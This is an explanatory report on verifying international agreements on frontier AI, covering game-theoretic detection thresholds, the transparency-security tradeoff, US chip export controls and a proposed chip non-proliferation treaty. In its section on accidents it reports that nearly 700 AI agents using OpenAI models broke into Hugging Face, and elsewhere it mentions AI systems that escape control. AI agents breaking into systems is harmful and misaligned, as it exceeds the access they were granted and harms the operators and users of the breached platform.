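# When AI verification regimes would be needed, and which institutions and actors would matter

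## What AI verification means and when it changes what states do

An AI verification regime is the set of rules, inspectors, technology and institutions that states use to check whether others are keeping agreed limits on advanced AI. None exists yet. As of December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI and an agreed incident channel, but no verified limits. Proposals for such limits mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and draw heavily on experience with nuclear, chemical and biological arms control.

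*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, defines verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. This includes satellite pictures, routine reporting and interviews with engineers, as well as on-site inspections. Governments care about verification because restraint puts a side that practises it alone at a disadvantage. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out, a state may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot trust others to do the same.

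Whether a treaty needs verification depends on how much a hidden violation would harm the other members. States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the verification problem, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought covert violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Harack and colleagues draw this contrast and expect governments to want strong assurance about AI because its strategic value may be high. That is a guess about how governments will come to see the technology, and much of the need for AI verification depends on it.

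### The state that proves and the state that checks

Harack and colleagues call a state that tries to demonstrate its compliance the Prover, and the state or international institution that assesses its claim the Verifier. Under a treaty between equals, each government has both roles and wants to learn a lot while revealing little. The researchers plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which here means a Prover that cheats wherever the Verifier couldn't catch it.

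A state can do some checking without the Prover's cooperation, using satellites, intelligence and other methods known as national technical means. Occasionally these are enough. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspectors because governments thought it infeasible to hide a naval build-up. AI is harder to check this way, because a satellite can show a data centre and its power supply but not the calculations inside. Spies and hackers may learn important things about those calculations, but Harack and colleagues doubt that espionage could give reliable, continuing access to everything a rival's data centres compute.

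Cooperative verification therefore usually starts from declarations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, uses declarations, measurements and inspections, together called safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. An AI treaty might similarly use a compute threshold. Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and the calculations done on them. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which a rule applies. Each Prover would declare its data centres and large training runs, and the Verifier would check the declarations.

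Baker and colleagues split that job in two. The Verifier has to confirm that declared uses of compute obey the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, either on seemingly idle chips in a known data centre or in an undisclosed facility. The second task is much harder, because a government can show that it has a capability by using it but has no such direct way to show that no secret team anywhere is building one. The finite supply of chips makes this somewhat easier, since the more chips a Prover accounts for, the fewer remain for a hidden project. This reasoning fails if the Prover also makes chips in secret, which is why Harack and colleagues do not rely on it alone.

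### What states might agree to

Most proposals for AI treaties aim at either non-proliferation or mutual limits, and "verification" means something different in each. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous capability from spreading to actors that do not yet have it. Mutual limits are restrictions that states with a capability accept on condition that their rivals do the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the same distinction for weapons generally: non-proliferation regimes try to prevent access to the underlying technology, while arms-limitation treaties allow production and restrict quantities.

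Under non-proliferation, the burden of proof therefore falls mainly on the states without the capability, which must show that they are not acquiring it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) explores one such arrangement, a Secure Chips Agreement that would do for advanced chips what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does for nuclear weapons and would build on existing export controls. The agreement could do little about an open-weight model after its release, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters. Under mutual limits, more of the burden would fall on the leading states, which would have to open their own most valuable laboratories and data centres to the rival they most distrust.

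Another design is a single international project, in which participating governments would pool their resources in one institution and ban the same work everywhere else. The partners would need to check what happens inside the project, as in a joint venture, and everyone would need to check that nobody is running a competing project, as under a ban. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) places such choices in a broader taxonomy of technology governance.

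Harack and colleagues divide agreements more finely, into five families based on what someone would have to check rather than on political ambition.

States can share knowledge, such as research findings, warnings about newly discovered hazards, or safety techniques. The United States did something like this when it shared permissive action links, devices that help a government keep central control of its nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. The recipient wants to know that the information is authentic and complete, and the sender wants to know that it will not leak or serve a forbidden purpose. A recipient may also distrust the technology itself. When the United States considered sharing nuclear control technology with Pakistan, the Pakistani government worried that it might allow the United States to stop Pakistan from using its own weapons.

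States can transfer resources, such as chips, remote access to a data centre, a finished model or a share of the money made from AI. The sender worries about resale and diversion. A recipient of chips also has reason to be careful, because someone may have tampered with them before delivery.

States can pool resources in a joint effort. It might be modest, or it might aim to build "defensive" AI against systems that have escaped control, or AI capable of transforming society. Members check that the institution uses their contributions for its stated purpose. The single project is an effort of this kind, combined with the ban.

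States can prepare for emergencies by building systems that detect dangerous computations, alert governments and respond. But a mechanism that can shut down a dangerous AI system in a crisis could also let an adversary shut down a useful one in a war.

States can also regulate AI by applying shared rules to its development or use, from tests before deployment to a ban on training very large models. This family includes limits on frontier AI and outright halts. The five families differ greatly in how easy they would be to verify. Pooling is the easiest, and rules on AI-enabled weapons are close to the hardest. Harack and colleagues present all five as ideal types and expect a real treaty to mix them.

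### Transparency against security

Verification can reveal more than whether a state is complying with an agreement. An inspector who visits a military base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base, or that the state's other forces are weaker than it claims. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory of arms control around this transparency-security tradeoff. In its model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns, by attacking or building up its own arms, than keep the deal. When deterring cheating requires more transparency than this limit allows, there is no deal, even though one would save both sides money and reduce the danger they face.

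If monitoring had no effect on the military balance, some imperfect level of it would always be enough to support an agreement, however tempting the forbidden weapon and however slow the response to a violation. On this account, states fail to control arms because inspectors looking for violations would also see information that could shift the military balance, not simply because states fear cheating.

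Iraq is their starkest case. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow the regime. The inspections therefore never reassured anyone, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses. France insisted on them because it had no other way to be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period covered only large warships, which states could track through espionage.

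Earlier scholars knew that worries about spying hindered arms control, but they attributed its failure more to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are an obstacle mainly because the tradeoff stops either side from accepting inspections that would satisfy them. They add that the arms races in their cases make up almost 40% of all arming over two centuries. That figure measures how big the races were, but we can't infer from it how much the tradeoff contributed to each one. The case studies do establish that governments with strong reasons to agree have refused inspections because of the tradeoff, in quite different periods and over different weapons.

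The severity of the tradeoff depends on what inspectors must see and what other secrets are nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which inspectors would check by visiting a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which could require visiting many military bases to look for a small activity that is easy to disguise. AI resembles both cases. A large data centre is conspicuous, but the same kind of chip can serve a commercial chatbot or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues give the example of chip location. A Verifier would like to confirm that every chip is where the Prover said it was, but an army that depends on those chips will not want a rival to know where they are.

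They also think the tradeoff could be avoided in principle, by a check that proved compliance and revealed nothing else. They describe two methods of approaching that ideal with cryptography and a jointly controlled data centre. Whether anyone can build such a check in time is a separate question from whether governments would want it.

### When checking changes the decision

A small model helps show when verification would change what states do. Its payoffs are arbitrary and do not estimate those of any actual government. Suppose two states have agreed to hold back a dangerous kind of AI development, and one is considering whether to continue in secret while the other complies. That state gets *T* if it cheats undetected, *R* if both states comply, and *P* in an open race. If the other state detects the cheating, it restarts its own development and the open race resumes.

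Let *q* be the chance of detection. Cheating then brings *P* with probability *q* and *T* the rest of the time, so its expected value is *qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*. Restraint pays when *R* is at least as large as that, which rearranges to

$$q \geq \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating undetected instead of showing restraint, and the denominator is what a cheating state loses if the other side finds out. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A state facing even odds of discovery would expect 3 from cheating, the same as from restraint.

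A hurried project might also cause an accident that harms the state running it as well as everyone else. This risk makes undetected cheating less attractive, because the cheater may not benefit from winning. It makes an open race even worse, because two hurried projects are running at once. If *T* falls to 3.5 and *P* to 0, with *R* unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14. Most of the drop comes from the change in *T*, since lowering *T* alone would give 0.2 and lowering *P* alone would give 0.4.

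| Situation | *T* | *R* | *P* | Chance of detection at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shared accident risk | 3.5 | 3 | 0 | about 0.14 |
| Cheating worse than mutual restraint | 2.5 | 3 | 0 | no checking needed |
| Race better than mutual restraint | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | no chance is high enough |

The last two rows show the limits of verification. When *T* is below *R*, a government expects cheating to leave it worse off even if nobody finds out, so it will comply without being checked. When *R* is below *P*, it would rather race than live under the agreement. The formula then gives a probability above 1 (1.125 with the numbers in the table), so even perfect inspection would not keep that government in. A state confident of winning the race at tolerable risk might well be in this position. Verification changes what states do only when *T* exceeds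 *R* and *R* exceeds *P*, a pattern game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also supports the accident step. It contains a simple model of two blocs in which the first to defect improves its chance of winning the race, but both lose the reduction in risk that the agreement provided. This reasoning holds only to the extent that governments believe the risk of an accident is real. A leadership that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that its own engineers can manage it, still faces the game in the first row.

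Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, arrives at the same threshold in a fuller model of a pause between two AI powers. With his illustrative payoffs (2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1.0 for a race), the required chance of detection is about 32%. Gan says that no evidence guides two of the underlying values, how much a country gains from surviving and how much from strategic control, so the percentage itself means little. A 32% chance of detection would give a rational government no reason to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would escape detection 68% of the time. A rival that could not tolerate even one successful breakout would therefore demand far more checking than deterrence requires.

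That reconciles the model with Harack and colleagues' expectation that high stakes make governments insist on *more* reliable verification. If a state fears an accident, a lower chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating, while a state that fears its rival's breakthrough demands more assurance that the rival is complying. Both fears may grow as AI improves, and the model does not settle which will matter more in negotiations.

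### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is time. It counts any detection as a success, but it may be too late to respond to a violation discovered after the cheat has pulled ahead, so *q* in the formula has to mean detection in time to respond. In Gan's calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. After a year-long pause that both countries have honored, that falls to 8.6 months, because their computing power has kept growing while their AI has not advanced. An inspectorate that takes ten months to find a breach would therefore be fast enough at the start of the treaty but too slow a year later.

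The threat to respond to cheating may also not be credible. The model assumes that a state that discovers cheating will restart the race, but it will do so only if racing is better for it than holding back while the other side advances. Gan shows that this requires the strategic position it would regain to outweigh the added cost and risk of catastrophe. The risk of an accident lowers the threshold by making the race worse, but if the risk is high enough, the victim of cheating may prefer to do nothing. A state that foresees this has little reason to fear being caught by inspectors.

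False alarms make restraint worth less, which raises the required chance of detection. If a compliant state runs a 10% risk that the other side wrongly accuses it and resumes the race, the required chance rises from 0.5 to 0.55 in the basic case and from about 0.14 to 0.23 in the accident case. Coe and Vaynman also leave false alarms out of their model, which allows only for missed violations. The two errors are hard to treat separately, because an inspectorate that becomes more sensitive to catch more cheats may also accuse more innocent parties.

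Checking costs money, and because transparency trades off against security, it can also expose the inspected state's secrets, which lowers *R* for that state. If inspections lower *R* from 3 to 2.5 in the basic case, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so past some point more intrusive checking is counterproductive.

Two governments will also seldom agree about the payoffs. One may see the basic case and the other the accident case, and a scheme that applies equally to both must then satisfy the less worried government. A third state outside the agreement can undermine the value of restraint for everyone inside it, and CNAS finds that arms control is more feasible when fewer countries are needed for it to work. Verification can make restraint a reasonable choice, but someone still has to propose it and be believed, because mutual racing remains a stable outcome in Gan's game even when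 every condition holds.

### Three questions and five views

Disputes about AI verification come down to three questions. The first is which events would convince governments that mutual restraint is better than a race, and that they cannot rely on that restraint without monitoring. The second is which institution could do the checking quickly enough to matter and without revealing the secrets of those it checks. The third is whether only the United States and China would have to take part, or also the middle powers, which have influence over AI rules or supply chains but lack frontier developers on the scale of those two countries.

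There are five competing answers to these questions. Some would rely on a technological lead instead of a treaty, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accepts that cooperation may be unnecessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around trained models preserve the American advantage. Others would confine frontier AI to a few states or one joint project, as the chip agreement and the US-led allied partnership that Belfield discusses would tend to do. A third group favours mutual checks between the United States and China because the race between these two governments is the most dangerous and because, as Gan also observes, rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large common stake. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,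 want a verified halt to dangerous advances until development can proceed safely. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, though since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. Supporters of an international inspection agency want a standing body modelled on the IAEA, which in Belfield's version would harmonise and monitor the rules that each country applies at home.

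## The case for relying on a technological lead instead of a treaty

The Trump administration holds that the United States can manage the dangers of AI by staying ahead of China, and that an international agreement would threaten that lead. The Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "We are leading China, and all others" and warning that regulation would help China. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. But he accepts that AI has "some bad elements", and said at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that "we have to watch it".

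Some of this case rests on doubts about verification. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, contrasted China with the Soviet Union and said that this time "we don't have trust and we can't verify". AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* recounts that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider a pause, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. Better inspections could in principle satisfy both men, but they would not address the worry that a limit on AI stops the leader first and lets the follower catch up. In the simple model above, a government with that worry may prefer an open race to mutual restraint, no matter how good detection is.

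Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden, uses the history of arms control to support this worry in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. Nearly every treaty in which Washington and Moscow limited strategic weapons preserved a rough parity that already existed. SALT II, START and New START set identical caps on both sides' nuclear delivery vehicles. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required the Soviet Union to eliminate 1,846 missiles and the United States only 846, but Mikhail Gorbachev had by then concluded that his country could not afford to continue the race. McGuire finds no case in which the leading state gave up its overall advantage by treaty, or in which the trailing state accepted limits on a critical technology before deciding that it had lost. China is behind in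 AI and still thinks it can win, so he expects no deal until Washington has convinced it that it can't. A handful of treaties between Washington and Moscow is thin evidence for a general rule, but a state that expects to overtake its rival has an obvious reason to refuse a freeze.

The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a defence think tank, adds that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology. It describes AI competition as a contest over inputs such as chips, factories, talent and energy. A leader can deny a rival some of those inputs without negotiating.

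The lead might also be a defence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use to hack. He did not explain why, but he probably meant that whoever has the stronger model first can find and fix weaknesses in their own software before an attacker's model can exploit them.

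Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, accepts part of this argument in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, provided that chip controls are strong and trained models are very secure. The case for doing without a treaty depends heavily on whether the United States can meet both conditions.

### How export controls work without a treaty

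Export controls are a form of non-proliferation that does not require the target country's consent. The United States can impose them because American companies design the leading AI chips.

A company that wants to send advanced chips to a restricted buyer first applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists several conditions for the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity that goes to American customers for domestic use, buyers must follow screening procedures, and a third party in the United States must test the chips.

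Nvidia ships its chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and resell them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate in December 2026 that no single company could stop smuggling through such a complicated supply chain, according to *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site. A licence that names an honest first buyer is therefore little evidence of where the chips will be a year later.

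After chips are delivered, someone has to check where they are and who is using them. If a smuggler moves servers from Malaysia to China, a location check can reveal it. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, location checks won't detect it because no chip moves. Only customer records would show the rental, and they would have to identify who owns the customer, because the customer may be a local subsidiary or a middleman.

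As a last step, BIS can penalise a company by refusing it further licences or putting it on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that face special restrictions on American goods. These penalties can deter violations because a data centre operator that breaks the rules usually wants more chips later. They deter much less when the buyer is a shell company that its owners can replace.

This system needs many of the tools of a verification regime, even though there is no agreement to comply with. BIS acts as the Verifier, and private companies are the Provers. The United States can check others without admitting Chinese inspectors to its own laboratories, so it avoids much of the transparency-security tradeoff. But it also has no right to inspect Chinese data centres, and learns about the work there only through intelligence or what Chinese developers publish.

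### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips used to be a large gap in the controls. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly say whether renting out the chips counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose in the list of importers as data centres there served Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

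*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, explicitly covers such rentals. The agency released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a significant volume of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such a customer get 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

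"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of each operation in bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports a similar figure of 750 H100s or H200s. If 750 H100s ran for a year at 40% of peak speed, they would perform a little under 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the usual estimate for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough chips at one site for modest projects but not for a frontier training run. The threshold counts linked data centres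 together, so a company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected sites, though it would have trouble training one large model on them without linking them.

Companies do much of the checking. BIS expects a supplier to keep records of how a data centre screens its customers and their owners. If the data centre refuses to provide this information, the supplier must presume a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia has said it will make companies that resell computing power use a tool to verify their users' identity and location, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026). This would extend the check to remote customers, but it depends on the reseller's honesty, and a user can hide behind an intermediary.

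The rule also puts pressure on governments. It requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to let chips leak. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. BIS also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. So the United States can do without China's signature, but it still needs other governments to supply information or enforce the rules. It gets their cooperation partly by threatening their access to chips.

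The rule's legal authority is less certain. BIS formerly advised that providing computing power was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had also urged Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. A data centre that loses Chinese business may now have grounds to challenge the rule.

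### Selling the older chips

The administration allows some chip sales to China. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, and in January 2026 BIS began reviewing license applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming denial. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the agency, said controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang argues that a ban would give Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, a protected home market in which to improve its products. On this view, the US lead lasts longer if China keeps buying American chips that are a generation or two old.

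By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that the two firms had asked to sell. These figures, from a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), count approvals, not deliveries. The German article cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China will have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the approved chips would amount to roughly half of that total.

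Far fewer H200s arrived at first. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion from licensed sales of the H200 and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. By then about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Bessent says the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under licence and attributes low sales to "a paucity of orders". But the stock in Hong Kong suggests that Beijing's import restrictions were also holding deliveries back. If so, China's supply of H200s is a poor measure of how strict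 American policy has been.

Congress may soon take some of these choices away from the president. According to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, congressional leaders had agreed by 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence package, though none was yet law. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, and the MATCH Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chip-making tools.

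### How long the lead is and how it could leak

In July 2026, McGuire estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) that China was six to eight months behind the United States. McGuire's September estimate was six months to a year. Both are an analyst's judgments. A joint assessment by the American and British governments, which McGuire cites, is firmer but narrower. It found that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, was about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities. Moonshot claims that K3 is comparable to the best American models.

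K3 is an open-weight model, and McGuire thinks it is probably the best one available. The six-month figure is therefore also a rough estimate of how long American companies can keep a new hacking capability to themselves before anyone with enough hardware can download a similar model and remove its safeguards. Defenders can do a lot in six months, but in this case the lead only delays the spread of a dangerous capability.

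People draw opposite conclusions from how China has kept up. In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026), the journalist Sebastian Mallaby argues that the chip controls have failed. McGuire replies, in effect, that the United States has not enforced them properly. The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American laboratories by distillation. Distillation means querying another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and training on its answers. If the White House's account is true, China's progress depends on access that Washington could restrict. The Institute for Progress estimates that China gets about 23% of its AI computing power from abroad, and that remote access would have supplied around half of its growth in 2027. The German article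 relays an ABC News report that several Chinese laboratories are stretching their release cycles from six months to a year or more. The November rule will test the two explanations, because if McGuire is right, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027.

Keeping a technological lead depends heavily on enforcing export controls, and the enforcement record is poor. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* cites a congressman who says Huang conceded under oath in December 2026 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, since 2024 on suspicion of smuggling, which it denies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with military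 ties bought H200s in October despite being on an export blacklist. A two-year investigation lasts longer than a lead of six to twelve months. Penalties that late may deter other smugglers, but they cannot undo a training run that the smuggled chips made possible.

The enforcers also have competing priorities. Trump has held back from harsher measures against smuggling partly because China could restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. A treaty would face similar pressures, but supporters of a lead can't assume that a government will enforce its own rules more consistently than it would enforce an agreement.

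Theft could erase the lead much faster than smuggling. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights, the parameters that training produces, would have the finished model without paying for the training run. McGuire says distillation reproduces only part of the training process, so it is less serious. Chips still matter in both cases because serving a large model to many users takes many of them, but a few stolen copies could be enough for an intelligence agency or a small group of hackers.

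Recent policy has done little about MIRI's second condition. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule formally abolishes the previous administration's export control on model weights. BIS had never enforced that control, and a licence requirement would not have stopped a thief. But the rule's main provisions do not replace it with a security standard for laboratories, and the three bills in Congress concern chips and chipmaking machines.

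In the longer term, China's own chips limit how far the United States can rely on its lead. Bessent thinks they are "probably many years behind", and supply remains tight. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. An earlier launch does not show that Huawei can make enough chips or that they will match Nvidia's. If it does both, export controls will lose most of their effect, and the United States will have no inspection rights to fall back on.

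### Accidents in the leading country

A lead over China does not protect against an accident in an American laboratory. The companies with the strongest models are likely to encounter new kinds of failure first. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents using OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to another VOA report.

Supporters of a lead can answer that the US government needs no treaty to regulate its own companies. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that US officials already use export controls to decide which models companies may release to the public and which they may offer only to approved users, and criticises the practice. A lead also makes it easier to be cautious. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for slower development while urging democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". On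 Gan's figures, a leader with a six-month advantage could pause for several months to fix a problem and still be ahead.

This is a good reply if the leader is willing to slow down and let its lead shrink. Trump's claim that regulation could let China overtake the United States suggests otherwise, and a government that fears losing its advantage may feel least able to pause when the gap is small. The release controls that MacCarthy describes also come too late for an accident during training or testing. And American rules cannot make a Chinese laboratory careful. Chip controls may leave it with less capable systems, but a laboratory struggling to catch up has reason to hurry.

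McGuire accepts that the United States and China will eventually need to negotiate an agreement to ensure that neither deploys a model that endangers the public. He sees the lead as a way to get better terms once China has concluded that it cannot catch up. This plan works only if the gap grows large enough to discourage China before either country builds something it cannot control. In July he judged that China was not falling further behind.

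## The case for limiting frontier AI to a few states or one joint project

American export controls bind countries that never agreed to them and offer little in return. A non-proliferation treaty would turn similar restrictions into a bargain in which most states give up developing frontier AI and the few that continue share the benefits. Supporters think the strongest states would accept such a treaty more readily than limits on themselves. The treaty would also leave fewer developers who could cause an accident or have a dangerous model stolen, and fewer suspects if someone broke the rules.

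### The nuclear bargain

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but forbids them to help others get any. Every other member renounces nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

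Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the non-profit Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are enthusiastic about the IAEA because of this help, which ranges from radiotherapy to building power plants. The promise to disarm has been kept far less well, which CNAS attributes to the military value of nuclear weapons. They are more horrible than chemical weapons, but no other weapon can do what they do, so the nuclear powers have kept them even though most states have stopped using chemical weapons.

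Still, about 190 states have signed the NPT, and only nine states in the world have nuclear weapons. The bargain is only part of the reason. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the great powers also gave security guarantees to states that complied and threatened states that did not.

An AI treaty would need new versions of all these terms. The NPT could define nuclear-weapon states as those that had tested a weapon before a set date, because a nuclear test is hard to miss. No comparable event shows that a state has frontier AI, and the frontier moves every few months. The United States and China would qualify today because their companies build the leading models. Other states would give up training runs above a compute threshold, or give up buying enough chips for them. That may be a bigger sacrifice than giving up nuclear weapons, because a country can generate nuclear power without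 making weapons, whereas its businesses and army use the same chips and models.

Paul Scharre of CNAS described one version of the bargain to CyberScoop in 2023. The regime would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models, and monitor who is training very capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful work such as scientific research. They would use the models over the internet, so the provider could watch for misuse and refuse to help with biological weapons. The outline includes no equivalent of the disarmament promise, so the countries that have the most capable models could go on building stronger ones.

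### A treaty about chips

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement borrows from Article III of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to non-nuclear states unless IAEA safeguards apply. Members of the chip agreement would likewise export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international AI agency had found compliant with its safeguards.

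Belfield would build the system in four stages. Members would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough initially. Members would then make the last recorded holder responsible for any chip that disappeared, and auditors would make random checks. A small sample can reveal a lot because a frontier data centre needs so many chips. If 1% of the chips in the registry were missing, an auditor who picked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

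In the third stage, members would require security features in the chips themselves. A chip might respond to a timed signal to show roughly where it is, or stop working properly unless another party kept renewing its permission. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agreement only in the last stage.

The threat to withhold chips is serious because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years. A country that left the agreement would fall steadily behind. The restriction would also leave ordinary computing unaffected, since the best AI chips are only about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to an estimate that Belfield helped produce.

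The agreement's rules are fairer than the NPT's, because the chip-producing countries would have to regulate frontier training at home and any importer could qualify by doing the same. But the penalty would hurt an importer far more than the United States, whose companies design the chips. Belfield expects the agency to start without China, but argues that the agreement would at least give China a way to regain access to advanced chips. That offer is less attractive now than it was in 2024, because the US government now licenses sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

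Belfield also judged that smuggling was small and that a Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. The enforcement record since then makes that view of smuggling look too optimistic. A registry would probably help because it would track each chip after its first sale.

### Three regimes compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare non-proliferation with two more ambitious alternatives. Under their version of non-proliferation, "NPT+", a small club of states would have the technology, norms would govern how they use it, and everyone else would receive economic help. The first alternative is verified limits, under which all states would accept caps on what they may develop. The second is an international monopoly, a single joint project with a ban on competitors.

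| Regime | What outsiders must check | Historical precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ | Mostly goods that cross borders | The NPT and export-control groups | Club members may go on racing |
| Verified limits | What each state does in its own facilities | No clear case that binds major powers | Inspections may be too intrusive or too slow |
| International monopoly | Whether anyone else has the key inputs | A failed plan of 1946 | Someone may capture the monopoly |

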